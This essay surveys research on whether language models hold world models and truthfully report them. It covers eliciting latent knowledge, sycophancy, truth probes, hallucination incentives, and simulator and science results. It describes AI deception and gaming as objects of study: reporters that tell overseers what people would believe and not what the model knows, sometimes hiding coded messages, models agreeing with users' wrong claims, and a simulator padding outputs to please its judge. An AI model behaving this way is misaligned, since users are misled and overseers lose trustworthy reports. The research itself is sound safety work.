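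Whether a model "stores facts" depends partly on what counts as storing. Nobody has found the sentence "Austin is the capital of Texas" written in a network's weights, and the model must produce the activity for Texas anew for each question. If Barenholtz means only that a model has nothing like a written record, he may well be right, and models' trouble reversing facts fits this view. But the weights reliably lead from Texas to Austin and from California to Sacramento. That is enough for the world-model claim, which requires only a state that tracks the matter and affects the answer.

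His view fits ordinary writing better. When Claude continued the Spanish passage, the readable concept "Spanish" appeared to play no part, and Claude wrote just as fluently after the researchers replaced it. A model that can write good Spanish without using that concept may also be able to write a convincing paragraph about boiling water on a mountain without using the air pressure, even if it would use the pressure when asked for the temperature.

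## Telling what the model knows from what a person would say

Even when an intervention shows that a model uses the air pressure to work out a boiling point, we need more evidence to claim that its answer reports what it knows. A model that tracks the pressure might still output whatever a person would say.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a hypothetical exchange in which someone asks a language model what happens if you break a mirror, and it answers that you get seven years of bad luck. When the person asks whether that is really true, the model answers that it is just a superstition. Both answers are good predictions of how such texts usually continue. The first answer was wrong even though the model had the information it needed to give a true one.

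A system that answers questions could be a human predictor, which outputs what a person would say, whatever its own world model contains, or an honest translator, which puts the contents of its world model into human terms. The two give the same answer to any question that people get right.

### The cat and the hacked camera

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, worked out in 2021 where the two come apart. In his account, a person's world model consists of a set $S$ of possible histories, such as "the cat slept on the sofa all afternoon", a probability $P$ for each history, and a function $O$ that gives what the person would observe in each. If an idealised person observes $\omega$ and hears a question $q$, the answer is

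$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\big).$$

The person works out how likely each history is, given what they have seen, and answers accordingly.

The AI's world model has the same parts, $S'$, $P'$ and $O'$, but its histories may be made of very different things. A person thinks of a cat and a sofa, while the AI may track thousands of small patches of matter. An honest translator therefore needs a map $c$ that turns each of the AI's histories into one that a person could describe:

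$$\text{HonestAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c\big(P'(s' \mid O'(s')=\omega)\big)\big).$$

Now suppose you are away from home and ask whether the cat is in the living room. The camera shows a cat on the sofa, but the cat is out and a hacker is replaying yesterday's recording. The faint noise in the picture matches yesterday's exactly. Your world model treats noise as meaningless, so you have no reason to suspect anything. The AI's world model includes how cameras produce noise, so it gives the replay a high probability.

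| | The cat is there and the camera works | The cat is out and a hacker replays old video |
|---|---|---|
| What the video shows | a cat on the sofa | a cat on the sofa |
| Honest translator | "Yes" | "No" |
| Human predictor | "Yes" | "Yes" |

The human predictor has the same world model as the honest translator, including the replay, but it uses that model only to get the video. It then predicts what a person would conclude from the video. You would have understood the answer "No, someone is replaying a recording", so the problem isn't that the truth is too strange to put into words.

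Even an honest translator leaves out details that people have no concepts for. If the AI tracks the bacteria in Alice's lungs and the person has no concept of bacteria, the best translation may be "Alice is sick". Christiano at first expected this loss of detail to be a severe problem, but he came to think it was probably tolerable, because events that people can't describe matter mainly through consequences that they can describe.

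### Why training may favour the human predictor

People usually supply the answers that a model learns from, and people make mistakes. Suppose someone trains a system on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the people who wrote the answer key got 20 wrong. A perfect human predictor would match the key on all 1,000, while an honest translator with a perfect world model would match it on 980.

The training penalty makes the difference look larger. If each system gives its chosen answer a probability of 99%, the human predictor's total penalty is about 10 and the honest translator's is about 102. Training would push towards the human predictor, which is wrong about the world 20 times.

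Correcting all 20 answers doesn't solve the problem. Both systems then match the key on every question, so the outcome depends on which kind of system training tends to produce.

Christiano had two reasons to worry about that. The first is that a capable AI may already contain a detailed model of people, since people are part of the world it predicts. A human predictor can reuse that model, while an honest translator has to learn how the AI's internal states correspond to human words. In his made-up example, specifying the world model takes a trillion bits, the human predictor needs 1,000 more, and the honest translator needs 10,000 more. Training biased towards simpler solutions would then find the human predictor.

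His second reason applies even if the AI has no ready-made model of people. The map $c$ might be so complicated that it is simpler to learn how a person draws conclusions from observations.

Both reasons seem stronger to me for language models than for most other systems. A language model first learns to predict what people write, and Sutton objects on this basis that such models predict what people say and not what will happen. Later training on tasks with checkable results tends to weaken both reasons.

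### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this worry into a research problem, usually called ELK, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond. It takes in video from a camera, considers many possible actions, and predicts what the camera would show after each. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose videos they like.

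Some of those actions may let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. People would rate the resulting video as good. But to predict that video correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering. The problem is to get this information out of the AI.

An obvious method is to add a second output, the reporter, which reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers train it on simple scenes where people are certain what happened, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. But a reporter that predicts what a person would say would also answer every training question correctly, and it would fail to mention any theft that people couldn't detect.

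Christiano and colleagues don't define "knows", but they list signs that together make a clear case of it. The question is about something concrete, the right and wrong answers are very different, and the AI can predict how people use the relevant words. Some feature of the AI's computation also tracks the fact, and this improves the AI's predictions. That last condition is close to the definition of a world model.

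### Better answer keys

If people's mistakes are the problem, someone better informed could write the answers. In one proposal, a person operates the vault and tries to fool observers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check numbers 12, 90 and 17 and conclude that all is well. The operator knows what happened and writes the correct answer, so a reporter that predicts what the observers would say gets it wrong.

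Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that predicts the answers of a more careful person who checks all hundred. Its answers would match the operator's, but it would still miss an attack that relies on an undiscovered property of transistors.

The same thing happens in the invented example if a second team corrects 15 of the 20 wrong answers. A system that predicts the first team's answers then matches only 985 of the 1,000, and the honest translator matches 995. But a system that predicts the second team's answers matches all 1,000.

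A human predictor goes wrong on fewer questions when people are better informed, and AI assistants could help people learn much more. But training a network to find a regularity may take much less effort than the research needed to explain it to anyone. For example, a network might predict how proteins fold long before an assistant could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. People would then always understand less than the AI they were checking.

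### Penalising the wrong kind of reporter

Other proposals don't change the answers but try to make the human predictor harder to learn. One is to penalise complexity, which would help if the translator is simpler than the human predictor. The predictor has to include a whole person's way of reasoning, while the translator may only have to look up where the diamond is. If the AI tracks what is at each point in space, the translator can easily check whether a diamond is at any point inside the vault. But an AI might represent the world in atoms or fields, or in a form that people wouldn't recognise at all. The translation could then keep getting longer, while the complexity of human reasoning stays the same.

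A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues thought it offered more hope. An honest translator can reuse the work the AI has already done to locate the diamond, while a human predictor has to start again from the video. Nobody has shown that the training questions could be made hard enough for this advantage to make training produce the honest translator.

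Another test is to change how the AI works inside and see whether the reporter's answers turn into nonsense. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares this to giving a supposed translator of Chinese a recording in Klingon. If the translation is just as smooth, the translator is probably making it up. But a reporter that only predicts what a person would say could pass by first checking whether the AI's inner workings look familiar and giving nonsense if they don't.

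In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000 each and 24 received $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win without solving the problem, as long as it survived every counterexample ARC had already published.

One winning idea was to require continuity. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. Raising the screen takes a second on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth, it takes about two milliseconds, which fits between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so an honest translator gives almost the same answers about both. A human predictor reports the theft on the first nine attempts but reports that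 the diamond is safe on the tenth.

But to penalise such jumps, the trainer needs to measure how much the world has changed, and the natural measure is how much the AI's activity has changed. If the AI stores something like sentences, inserting "not" barely changes its activity but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest translator's answers would jump too.

The other main families met similar trouble:

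| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | How a human predictor could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the AI's internal state | A real scene and a faked one look the same to a person, but the AI's state differs | Use the state as a source of random numbers, and vary the answers among those a person would find plausible |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | Honest answers carry useful information | Hide a coded message in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon |
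| Limit how much of the AI's activity the reporter can read | An honest answer needs the fact itself, while a prediction of human opinion needs the video | Exploit cases where it takes less activity to work out what people will believe than what is true |
| Edit the AI's state until one answer changes, and check that the other answers change sensibly | The edit should have realistic consequences if the answer reflects the AI's world model | Treat one part of the activity as a signal, read any edit to it as a coded instruction, and output what a person would expect |
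| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger AIs | Small updates may preserve honesty once a simple reporter has it | Switch to predicting people when the AI acquires an entirely new way of representing the world |

The fake response to edits doesn't necessarily undermine the experiments on Othello boards and on Texas and California. Training rewards the reporter in the counterexample for passing the test, but nobody trained the networks in those experiments to respond well to edits.

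### Grounds for optimism

ARC wanted a method that would work however the AI turned out to reason, so one conceivable counterexample was enough to reject a proposal, however unlikely. Several of these counterexamples require odd coincidences, such as a predictor of human answers that is much simpler than a translator and also good at sending coded messages. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that the obvious method works, because the AI has already formed a picture of the situation and the most natural way to answer may be to translate that picture.

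They were also not very worried about mistakes in the training labels. A trainer can penalise an answer only when it is clearly worse than some alternative, use an AI critic to point out labels that may be wrong, and recheck the few examples that most influence the result. If training favours honesty when the labels are perfect, it will still favour honesty when some small number of them are wrong.

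In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. His later estimates concern a different plan. He returned to lead ARC in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he describes an attempt to find mechanistic explanations of networks that are good enough to predict their behaviour without running them. Researchers could use such an explanation to predict when a model's accuracy would fall, for instance because it gives true answers only when its input appears to come from training.

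The plan assumes that good explanations exist, which Christiano considers very likely, and that finding them is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI that is broadly better than people makes its work obsolete. Researchers can check a particular model without solving the general problem, though, and they have looked for gaps between the information models contain and the answers they give.

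### Answers that follow the user

The simplest way to look for a gap between what a model knows and what it says is to keep a question the same and change what the user seems to believe. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had users suggest a wrong answer while adding that they weren't sure. This reduced the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 by up to 27%. They also found that people who rate answers for training tend to prefer those that match their own views, so training on these ratings would reward a model for agreeing with the user.

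A model may sensibly change its answer when a user's opinion is some evidence, as when someone who has lived in a town for years names its oldest church. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2023) ruled out this explanation by using sums that were obviously wrong, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Google's Flan-PaLM models generally rejected these sums when the user gave no opinion, but often accepted them when the user said they were correct. A user's opinion is not evidence about 1 + 1, so the models' answers no longer reflected what they had learned about addition. Some extra training on synthetic data reduced the effect.

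These models are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Some more recent evidence bears on a related question, whether models state one probability and act on another. Smolin and Wilder, who inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers and decisions, also checked whether that belief missed any information the answers and decisions contained. If a model reported a typical doctor's estimate of kidney disease but decided on screening from a better estimate of its own, its decisions would carry information about who was ill that the inferred belief lacked. For capable models, the amount of missed information was usually small.

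This is mildly reassuring because it counts against one kind of concealment, but it can't detect a model that both predicts a doctor's opinion and makes the decisions the doctor would make.

### Searching for truth inside the network

A probe could bypass the answer and read the truth directly from the activity. The difficulty is what to train it on, since a probe trained on people's labels may learn people's mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering it "yes" and the other "no", and recorded the activity for both. The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, $p_+$ and $p_-$, and training reduces

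$$\big(p_+ - (1-p_-)\big)^2 + \min(p_+,\,p_-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term keeps the probe from giving both statements 50%. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when misleading text in the prompt made a model's answers less accurate.

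Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) objected in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that properties other than truth also fit the formula. In most pairs, exactly one statement is true and exactly one is commonly believed. A probe that had found "commonly believed" would therefore score just as well, but it would be predicting what a person would say. They also found that probes other researchers had trained on labelled statements often failed on statements containing "not".

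In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text. The probe then often picked out what Alice thought instead of what was true.

Probes trained with labels have had more success where researchers could set up a model to contain the right answer but not give it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without the name could usually still read the right answer when it appeared. On a measure of how well scores separate true statements from false ones, the best method recovered 89% of the difference the name made, and 75% on questions harder than any the probe had trained on.

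This is close to the test ELK calls for, and the result is encouraging. But it is an easy version of the test, because the researchers knew the right answers and could check the probe against them. On a question nobody can answer, a probe for truth and a probe for expert opinion might disagree, and nobody could tell which was which.

### Answers that a model has but doesn't give

A model can also fail to state what it knows for reasons other than imitating people. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured this for factual questions in *Inside-Out*. They collected right and wrong answers to each question and defined a model's knowledge of it as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. Three right and four wrong answers make twelve pairs, so a model that ranks nine of them correctly has a knowledge score of 0.75.

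One study scored models' answers in two ways. The outer score used the probability the model gives to an answer's text. The inner score came from a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. Across three fairly small open models, the inner score showed about 40% more knowledge on average than the outer score. In some cases the probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

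Part of the gap may arise because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. Many people can't name the capital of Kazakhstan but would pick it from a list. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, unlike the model's own output. Even so, a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the fact. This also affects the first follow-up question about boiling water, since a model that fails to output 115 °C might still rank it above 120 °C.

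### When a model explains itself

Questions about the model's own workings are a special case. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, as a person would, but it had used a different method.

Ordinary training gives little reason to expect a model to explain its own arithmetic accurately. The training text contains almost nothing about how a particular network adds. Someone rating the model's explanation that it carried the 1 would probably approve, because the method and the answer are both correct. An honest translator would need a world model that includes the network's own activity, as well as a way to describe that activity in words.

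Some self-reports contain real information. Jan Betley and colleagues' model, for example, correctly described its code as insecure. A model may learn facts about its behaviour more easily than the steps of its calculations. Its failure to explain those steps is also no reason to doubt its answers about other things. People can correctly report that a face is familiar without knowing how they recognised it.

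ELK covers only what the AI has learned about the world. Its researchers would be satisfied if the AI answered that the diamond was gone, even if it couldn't explain how it had worked this out.

### Whose world an answer describes

Someone might ask a language model to answer as a physician in 1600, and then ask where blood comes from. The right answer in character is that the liver makes it from food. This describes what the physician believes, so it isn't a mistake or a lie, and the same model may answer correctly once the role-play ends.

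Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role Play with Large Language Models* that much of what chatbots output makes more sense as role-play. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person picks an object and then answers questions about it. When a language model plays, its character can claim to have an object in mind and answer each question sensibly when the model hasn't picked one. If you ask for the object and then regenerate the reply, the new reply may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

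Before deciding whether an answer is an honest report, we have to decide whose beliefs it is supposed to report. Smolin and Wilder list three candidates: the trained model, a single conversation, and the character the model is playing. They take these from the philosophical literature, including work by David Chalmers and by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman.

The physician may have beliefs by the interpretationist standard that Goldstein and Lederman summarise. If you assume he believes the liver makes blood, you can predict which diets he will recommend. The assumption doesn't help you predict what the model will output in another conversation, so it would be odd to attribute the belief to the model as a whole.

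Smolin and Wilder conclude from their experiment with written reasoning that, even without role-play, it will sometimes be useful to separate a model's beliefs within one conversation from those of the underlying model.

The helpful assistant is arguably also a character that companies have trained the model to play. Its answers may be closer to the model's world model than the physician's are, because raters penalise an assistant for falsehoods they notice. But the assistant could still have the raters' misconceptions. To find out whether the model has them too, researchers could ask it about the pressure cooker while it plays several roles, and read the pressure from its activity each time. If the activity represents 170 kPa in every role and only the cook answers 120 °C, the model knows the physics and gives the wrong answer because it is playing the cook.

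### A predictor of what is true

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025. Its researchers want to avoid confusing what is true with what people say by training a system they call Scientist AI. It has no goals of its own, and its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true.

An ordinary language model trained on a medical book from 1600 learns to produce sentences like the ones in it. The Predictor should treat "a physician wrote that the liver makes blood" and "the liver makes blood" as separate statements, because the first can be almost certain while the second is very unlikely. Galen's influence would explain why the physician wrote it, so the Predictor could account for the sentence without giving its claim a high probability.

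According to Potash, LawZero trains the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given the evidence and some starting assumptions. The Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can average over possible explanations of the evidence that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so the two methods should give the same probability, as the total-probability test requires. The most consistent ordinary models nearly pass that test without such training.

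In theory, only the correct posterior minimises LawZero's training objective. That would exclude the human predictor, because people's opinions aren't the correct posterior. But the guarantee applies to a perfectly trained system, and a real network won't be perfectly trained. Consistency alone can't restore the guarantee. Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising inconsistent answers, but suspected that a dishonest reporter could always find a false story that passed every check people could apply.

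The Predictor's answers also depend on its evidence. If it had only the medical books written before William Harvey, it might well give Galen's account a high probability. Part of Harvey's argument was a calculation showing that the heart pumps far more blood in an hour than the liver could make from food. One book containing that calculation should be enough to change the Predictor's answer, even if a thousand others still repeated Galen. A system that predicts what physicians write would still give Galen's account a high probability, because most of the books repeat it.

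## Checking answers against something other than text

Harvey's calculation could overturn Galen because it relied on things he could measure, such as how much blood a heart holds and how often it beats. We can likewise check a language model's answer against something that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, or we can compare it only with what people have written or would approve of.

Suppose a model answers that water in the cooker at 3,000 metres boils at 115 °C. An examiner can compare this with an answer key, a rater can decide whether it sounds right, and an engineer can put a thermometer in the cooker. Each way of judging can miss something:

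| Check | What it compares the answer with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | An answer that a person wrote earlier | Mistakes in the key, memorised answers, bad reasoning |
| Human rating | What the rater believes and likes | Errors the rater doesn't notice |
| Another model's rating | What the judging model finds convincing | Errors both models share, and text that flatters the judge |
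| Running code | What a program does on chosen inputs | Faults on inputs nobody tried |
| Proof checker | The rules of logic | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Laboratory test | What happens to a sample | Which part of a process produced the result |
| Later events | What happens after the prediction | Whether the forecaster was lucky |

Running code is a good test only if the inputs are varied. A program meant to calculate boiling points might pass tests at sea level and at 3,000 metres because it contains two stored replies, 100 °C and 90 °C. Its error would show up only if someone tested it at another height, such as 4,500 metres.

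### Questions the model has already seen

Companies train language models on so much text that it may include a test's questions, and even the answers. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model saw 300 of a test's 1,000 questions, with their answers, during training. If it gets all of those right and half of the rest, it scores 65%. The memorised answers are still true, so the accuracy claim holds for each of them, but the score overstates how well the model would do on new questions, where it would get only 50% right.

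Searching the training text for exact copies helps, but it misses translations, paraphrases and forum threads that discuss the answer. It is safer to change the numbers in a question, as with the pressure cooker, or to write new questions after training has ended. As another precaution, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, took its test cases from different sources than its training data. For one kind of training, it also had a model simulate a search engine for an invented world, so that a second model could find the answers only by searching. What the second model learned carried over to real search tasks.

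### Why guessing pays

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards guessing. If a model gives an answer that has probability $p$ of being right, and an error costs $c$ points, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,c.$$

For a model that is 30% sure of its answer, the choice looks like this:

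| Cost of an error | Expected score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0 |
| A third of a point | 0.07 | 0 |
| One point | −0.40 | 0 |

Guessing raises the expected score whenever $p$, the model's chance of being right, is above $c/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a one-point penalty, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a nine-point penalty only if it is more than 90% sure. With no penalty, it should always answer, because "I don't know" always scores zero and at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring a point. Kalai and colleagues prove this for right-or-wrong grading in general.

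On 100 questions like this one, a model that always guesses gives about 70 false answers and still ranks above a model that answers "I don't know." *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) finds the same incentive to guess in widely used tests. The multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA have no "I don't know" option. WildBench grades chats on a ten-point scale, so it could give partial credit for expressing uncertainty, but its guidelines suggest that such a response should score lower than a fair answer with minor fabrications.

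This matters for the report claim as well as for accuracy. If training rewards answers in the same way, a model learns to output its best guess in the same tone whether it assigns that guess a probability of 30% or 99%. A bare "115 °C" then leaves out that probability, which is part of what the model's internal state contains. Also asking for a probability, as Smolin and Wilder did, can recover some of this information.

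### Judges that like the wrong things

Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and they can't mark down an error they don't notice. Using a second language model as the judge is cheaper, but Kalai and colleagues cite research in which model judges accepted long wrong answers to mathematics problems.

A model in training can also learn to exploit the model that scores it. The Qwen team trained a model to predict a computer's output after a command and used a second model, the judge, to score the predictions. The first model began adding remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without improving its predictions. The team then based a tenth of the reward on fixed rules that such remarks couldn't affect, and set the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully determined.

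The team also tried something like a Turing test, rewarding predictions that the judge accepted as possible output from a real computer. Training made hardly any progress with this reward. When a prediction was almost identical to the real output, the judge had no good basis for choosing between them, so some of the best predictions lost the comparison.

Some developers test systems with language models in place of human users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulators built from language models, describes a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. Many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving, which made the tasks easier than they would be with real people. So language models also predict people imperfectly, even when that is their only task.

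### A proof in 73,000 lines

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the first row is $a, b$ and the second is $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) gives a larger example, a table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

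Written out in full, both formulas have $n!$ terms for a table with $n$ rows, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for 20 rows. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps for 20 rows. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications, meaning that no fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$ or $n^{100}$, is enough steps for every $n$.

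According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's result is that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

$$e^{\,c(\ln n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c(\ln n)^{1/3}}$$

for some constant $c$ above zero. The exponent on the right keeps growing with $n$, though very slowly, so it eventually passes any fixed power. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about $2^n$ steps, so the true number could still be far higher than either bound.

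Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's version runs to about 73,000 lines in 324 files, and that no mathematician had checked the 70-page paper when it came out. Aaronson considers the Lean versions much stronger assurance than journals normally require. People still need to confirm that the definitions are the intended ones, because a checker would also accept a valid proof about a function wrongly labelled "permanent". To do that, they need to read only the definitions and the final statement.

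This is close to the strongest possible evidence for the accuracy claim. Contamination can't explain it, because nobody had a proof for the model to memorise.

The evidence for the world-model claim is less direct, because a finished proof doesn't show how the model found it. The model can't have found it by blind luck, since even with only two options for each line there would be $2^{73{,}000}$ possible files. A checker that responds to every line makes the search far easier by rejecting wrong steps at once, but most valid steps don't lead towards the theorem, so something in the model must have favoured the ones that do. That could be a general grasp of how such calculations work, or a large collection of proof techniques that happened to be enough. The paper's explanation of the main idea can't settle which it was, since Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong even though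 its answer was right.

The proof also does little to rule out a human predictor, because specialists already expected the conjecture to be true. OpenAI and Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is better evidence. The hypothesis is roughly that the number of steps needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Many researchers had relied on it, so a system that only repeated what specialists would say would have defended it. The refutation led Aaronson to lower his confidence in the related conjecture P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and he raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs.

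### Proteins that stick

Sutton distinguishes mathematics from the physical world, where a system has to learn consequences from experience. Protein design is a better test of that part of his objection. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and a binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target. Whether a new binder sticks depends on the molecules, not on how convincing the argument for it sounds.

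OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports laboratory evidence that small proteins designed with GPT-6.2 bound to five targets. GPT-6.2 designed their three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose candidates for testing. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19%.

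The comparison with RFdiffusion is rough, because some targets are probably much easier than others. Eighteen of the 35 successful designs bound IL-17A and only one bound TrkA, according to a Japanese account, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). It also mentions OpenAI's caution that memorisation may have affected some of the computer-based tests in the same study. Memorisation is less of a concern for the laboratory result, provided the designs were new.

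The binding results support the accuracy claim for 35 designs and count against it for the other 287. How much they support the claim that GPT-6.2 has a world model of proteins is less clear, because the laboratory tested the combined work of several models. A random protein would almost never bind a chosen target, so chance is unlikely to explain the successes, but the specialised models may account for much of the success rate. One test would be to give those models shapes from a much cruder source and measure how far the success rate fell.

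Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, reports Anthropic's finding that Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with success rates of about 22 to 35%. Those rates are higher than GPT-6.2's, but they are weaker evidence about what the language model had learned, because Claude got its designs by running specialised programs, with a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to organise the work. Horsman concludes that Claude hadn't suddenly learned the physics of proteins.

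In another GPT-6 experiment, the models rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of 182 new versions bound. This 70% success rate is much higher than 10.9%, but the original antibodies already worked, so a model could do well by making cautious changes. A fair baseline would be the success rate of similar changes made without the model.

A laboratory can also send its results back to the model. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 proposed experiments to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, received the results and chose what to try next. This is closer to the learning from experience that Sutton has in mind. The cost of producing a protein fell by 40%. But trying many recipes and keeping the cheapest would also lower the cost, so the saving alone doesn't show how well GPT-5 predicted each experiment's outcome.

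### Predicting what a computer will do

A model's training text includes computer logs as well as speech. In these logs, a command is followed by whatever the computer printed, so a model that predicts the output is predicting what a machine did. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that text is full of actions and their consequences, so training on the next token can teach a model to predict what an action leads to.

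Researchers have turned this into a task of its own. Given a situation $s_t$ and an action $a_t$, the model $\mathcal M$ has to predict the text that comes back:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(s_t, a_t).$$

The result might be a web page, an error message or a reply from a person. The survey by Li and colleagues calls any system that does this a "text world model". "Simulator" is a clearer name, because the survey defines the term by output and so would include a system that looked up every result in a table.

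The Qwen team trained simulators on more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of software, including command lines, search engines and Android phones. To test them, the team took 2,170 cases from real sessions and had GPT-5.2 compare each prediction with what the software had returned. Details had to be correct only where they could be predicted. If someone had saved the word "hello" in a file and then opened it, the prediction had to show "hello", but a process number, which the computer assigns as it runs, only had to look valid.

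The best simulator scored 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.25. The scores average marks for things such as format and factual accuracy, so they are not the percentage of predictions that were right. They also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three the team tried, though all three ranked the simulators in nearly the same order. The simulators were weakest on facts. No model scored above 38 on simulating search engines, which requires knowing what is on the web.

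In another experiment, the team ran the final stage of a model's training on command lines alone. The model's score for command lines rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its score for search engines rose from 20.2 to 32.0. The team took this as a sign that the model had learned something general about how environments respond to actions. But the gains on other software appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very little time to learn how search engines behave. The model may instead have mostly learned to present what it already knew in a form the judge would score well.

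Even so, these results largely answer the objection that language models can predict only speech, at least for software. But software is a favourable case because computers automatically record their responses, whereas a physical process such as boiling water is recorded only if somebody measures it.

### Errors that build up

A simulator is most useful if it can run for many steps, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. If each step is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, a run of $n$ steps has no errors with probability $p^n$. If each step is 99% likely to be right, the probability of an error-free run is 61% for 50 steps and 13% for 200.

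Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, use this calculation to argue that language models are badly suited to long tasks. They also invented a game and wrote its rules in ordinary language. Language models that worked from text won about 11% of their games, while agents that received the exact state of the game won about 79%. But those agents had also trained on the game by trial and error, so the gap could reflect practice as much as access to the state. The comparison also covers only one small game.

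The calculation assumes that every error is fatal and that nothing corrects it. *From Word to World* (2025) tests how far this is true. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model to simulate text games, let an agent play inside the simulator, and then repeated its actions in the real game. In three structured games, 96%, 91% and 92% of the plans that had succeeded in the simulator also worked in the real game.

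In more open-ended settings, the simulators tended to drift from reality. Giving them real observations along the way greatly reduced the drift, since each observation replaced a guess with what had actually happened. The simulators also did worse when an agent behaved differently from the agents in the training data, much as detours ruined the routes of the taxi network trained on perfect trips.

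Whether an error matters depends on what someone does with the prediction. If a simulator predicts a shop's web page perfectly except that it shows "in stock" instead of "out of stock", almost all the text is right, but a buyer would act differently. If it gets all the advertisements wrong instead, much more of the text is wrong, but the buyer would do the same thing. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether an agent would make the same decision in the simulated setting as in the real one. Training simulators to pass this test improved their predictions over long runs in the main setting, but results elsewhere were more mixed.

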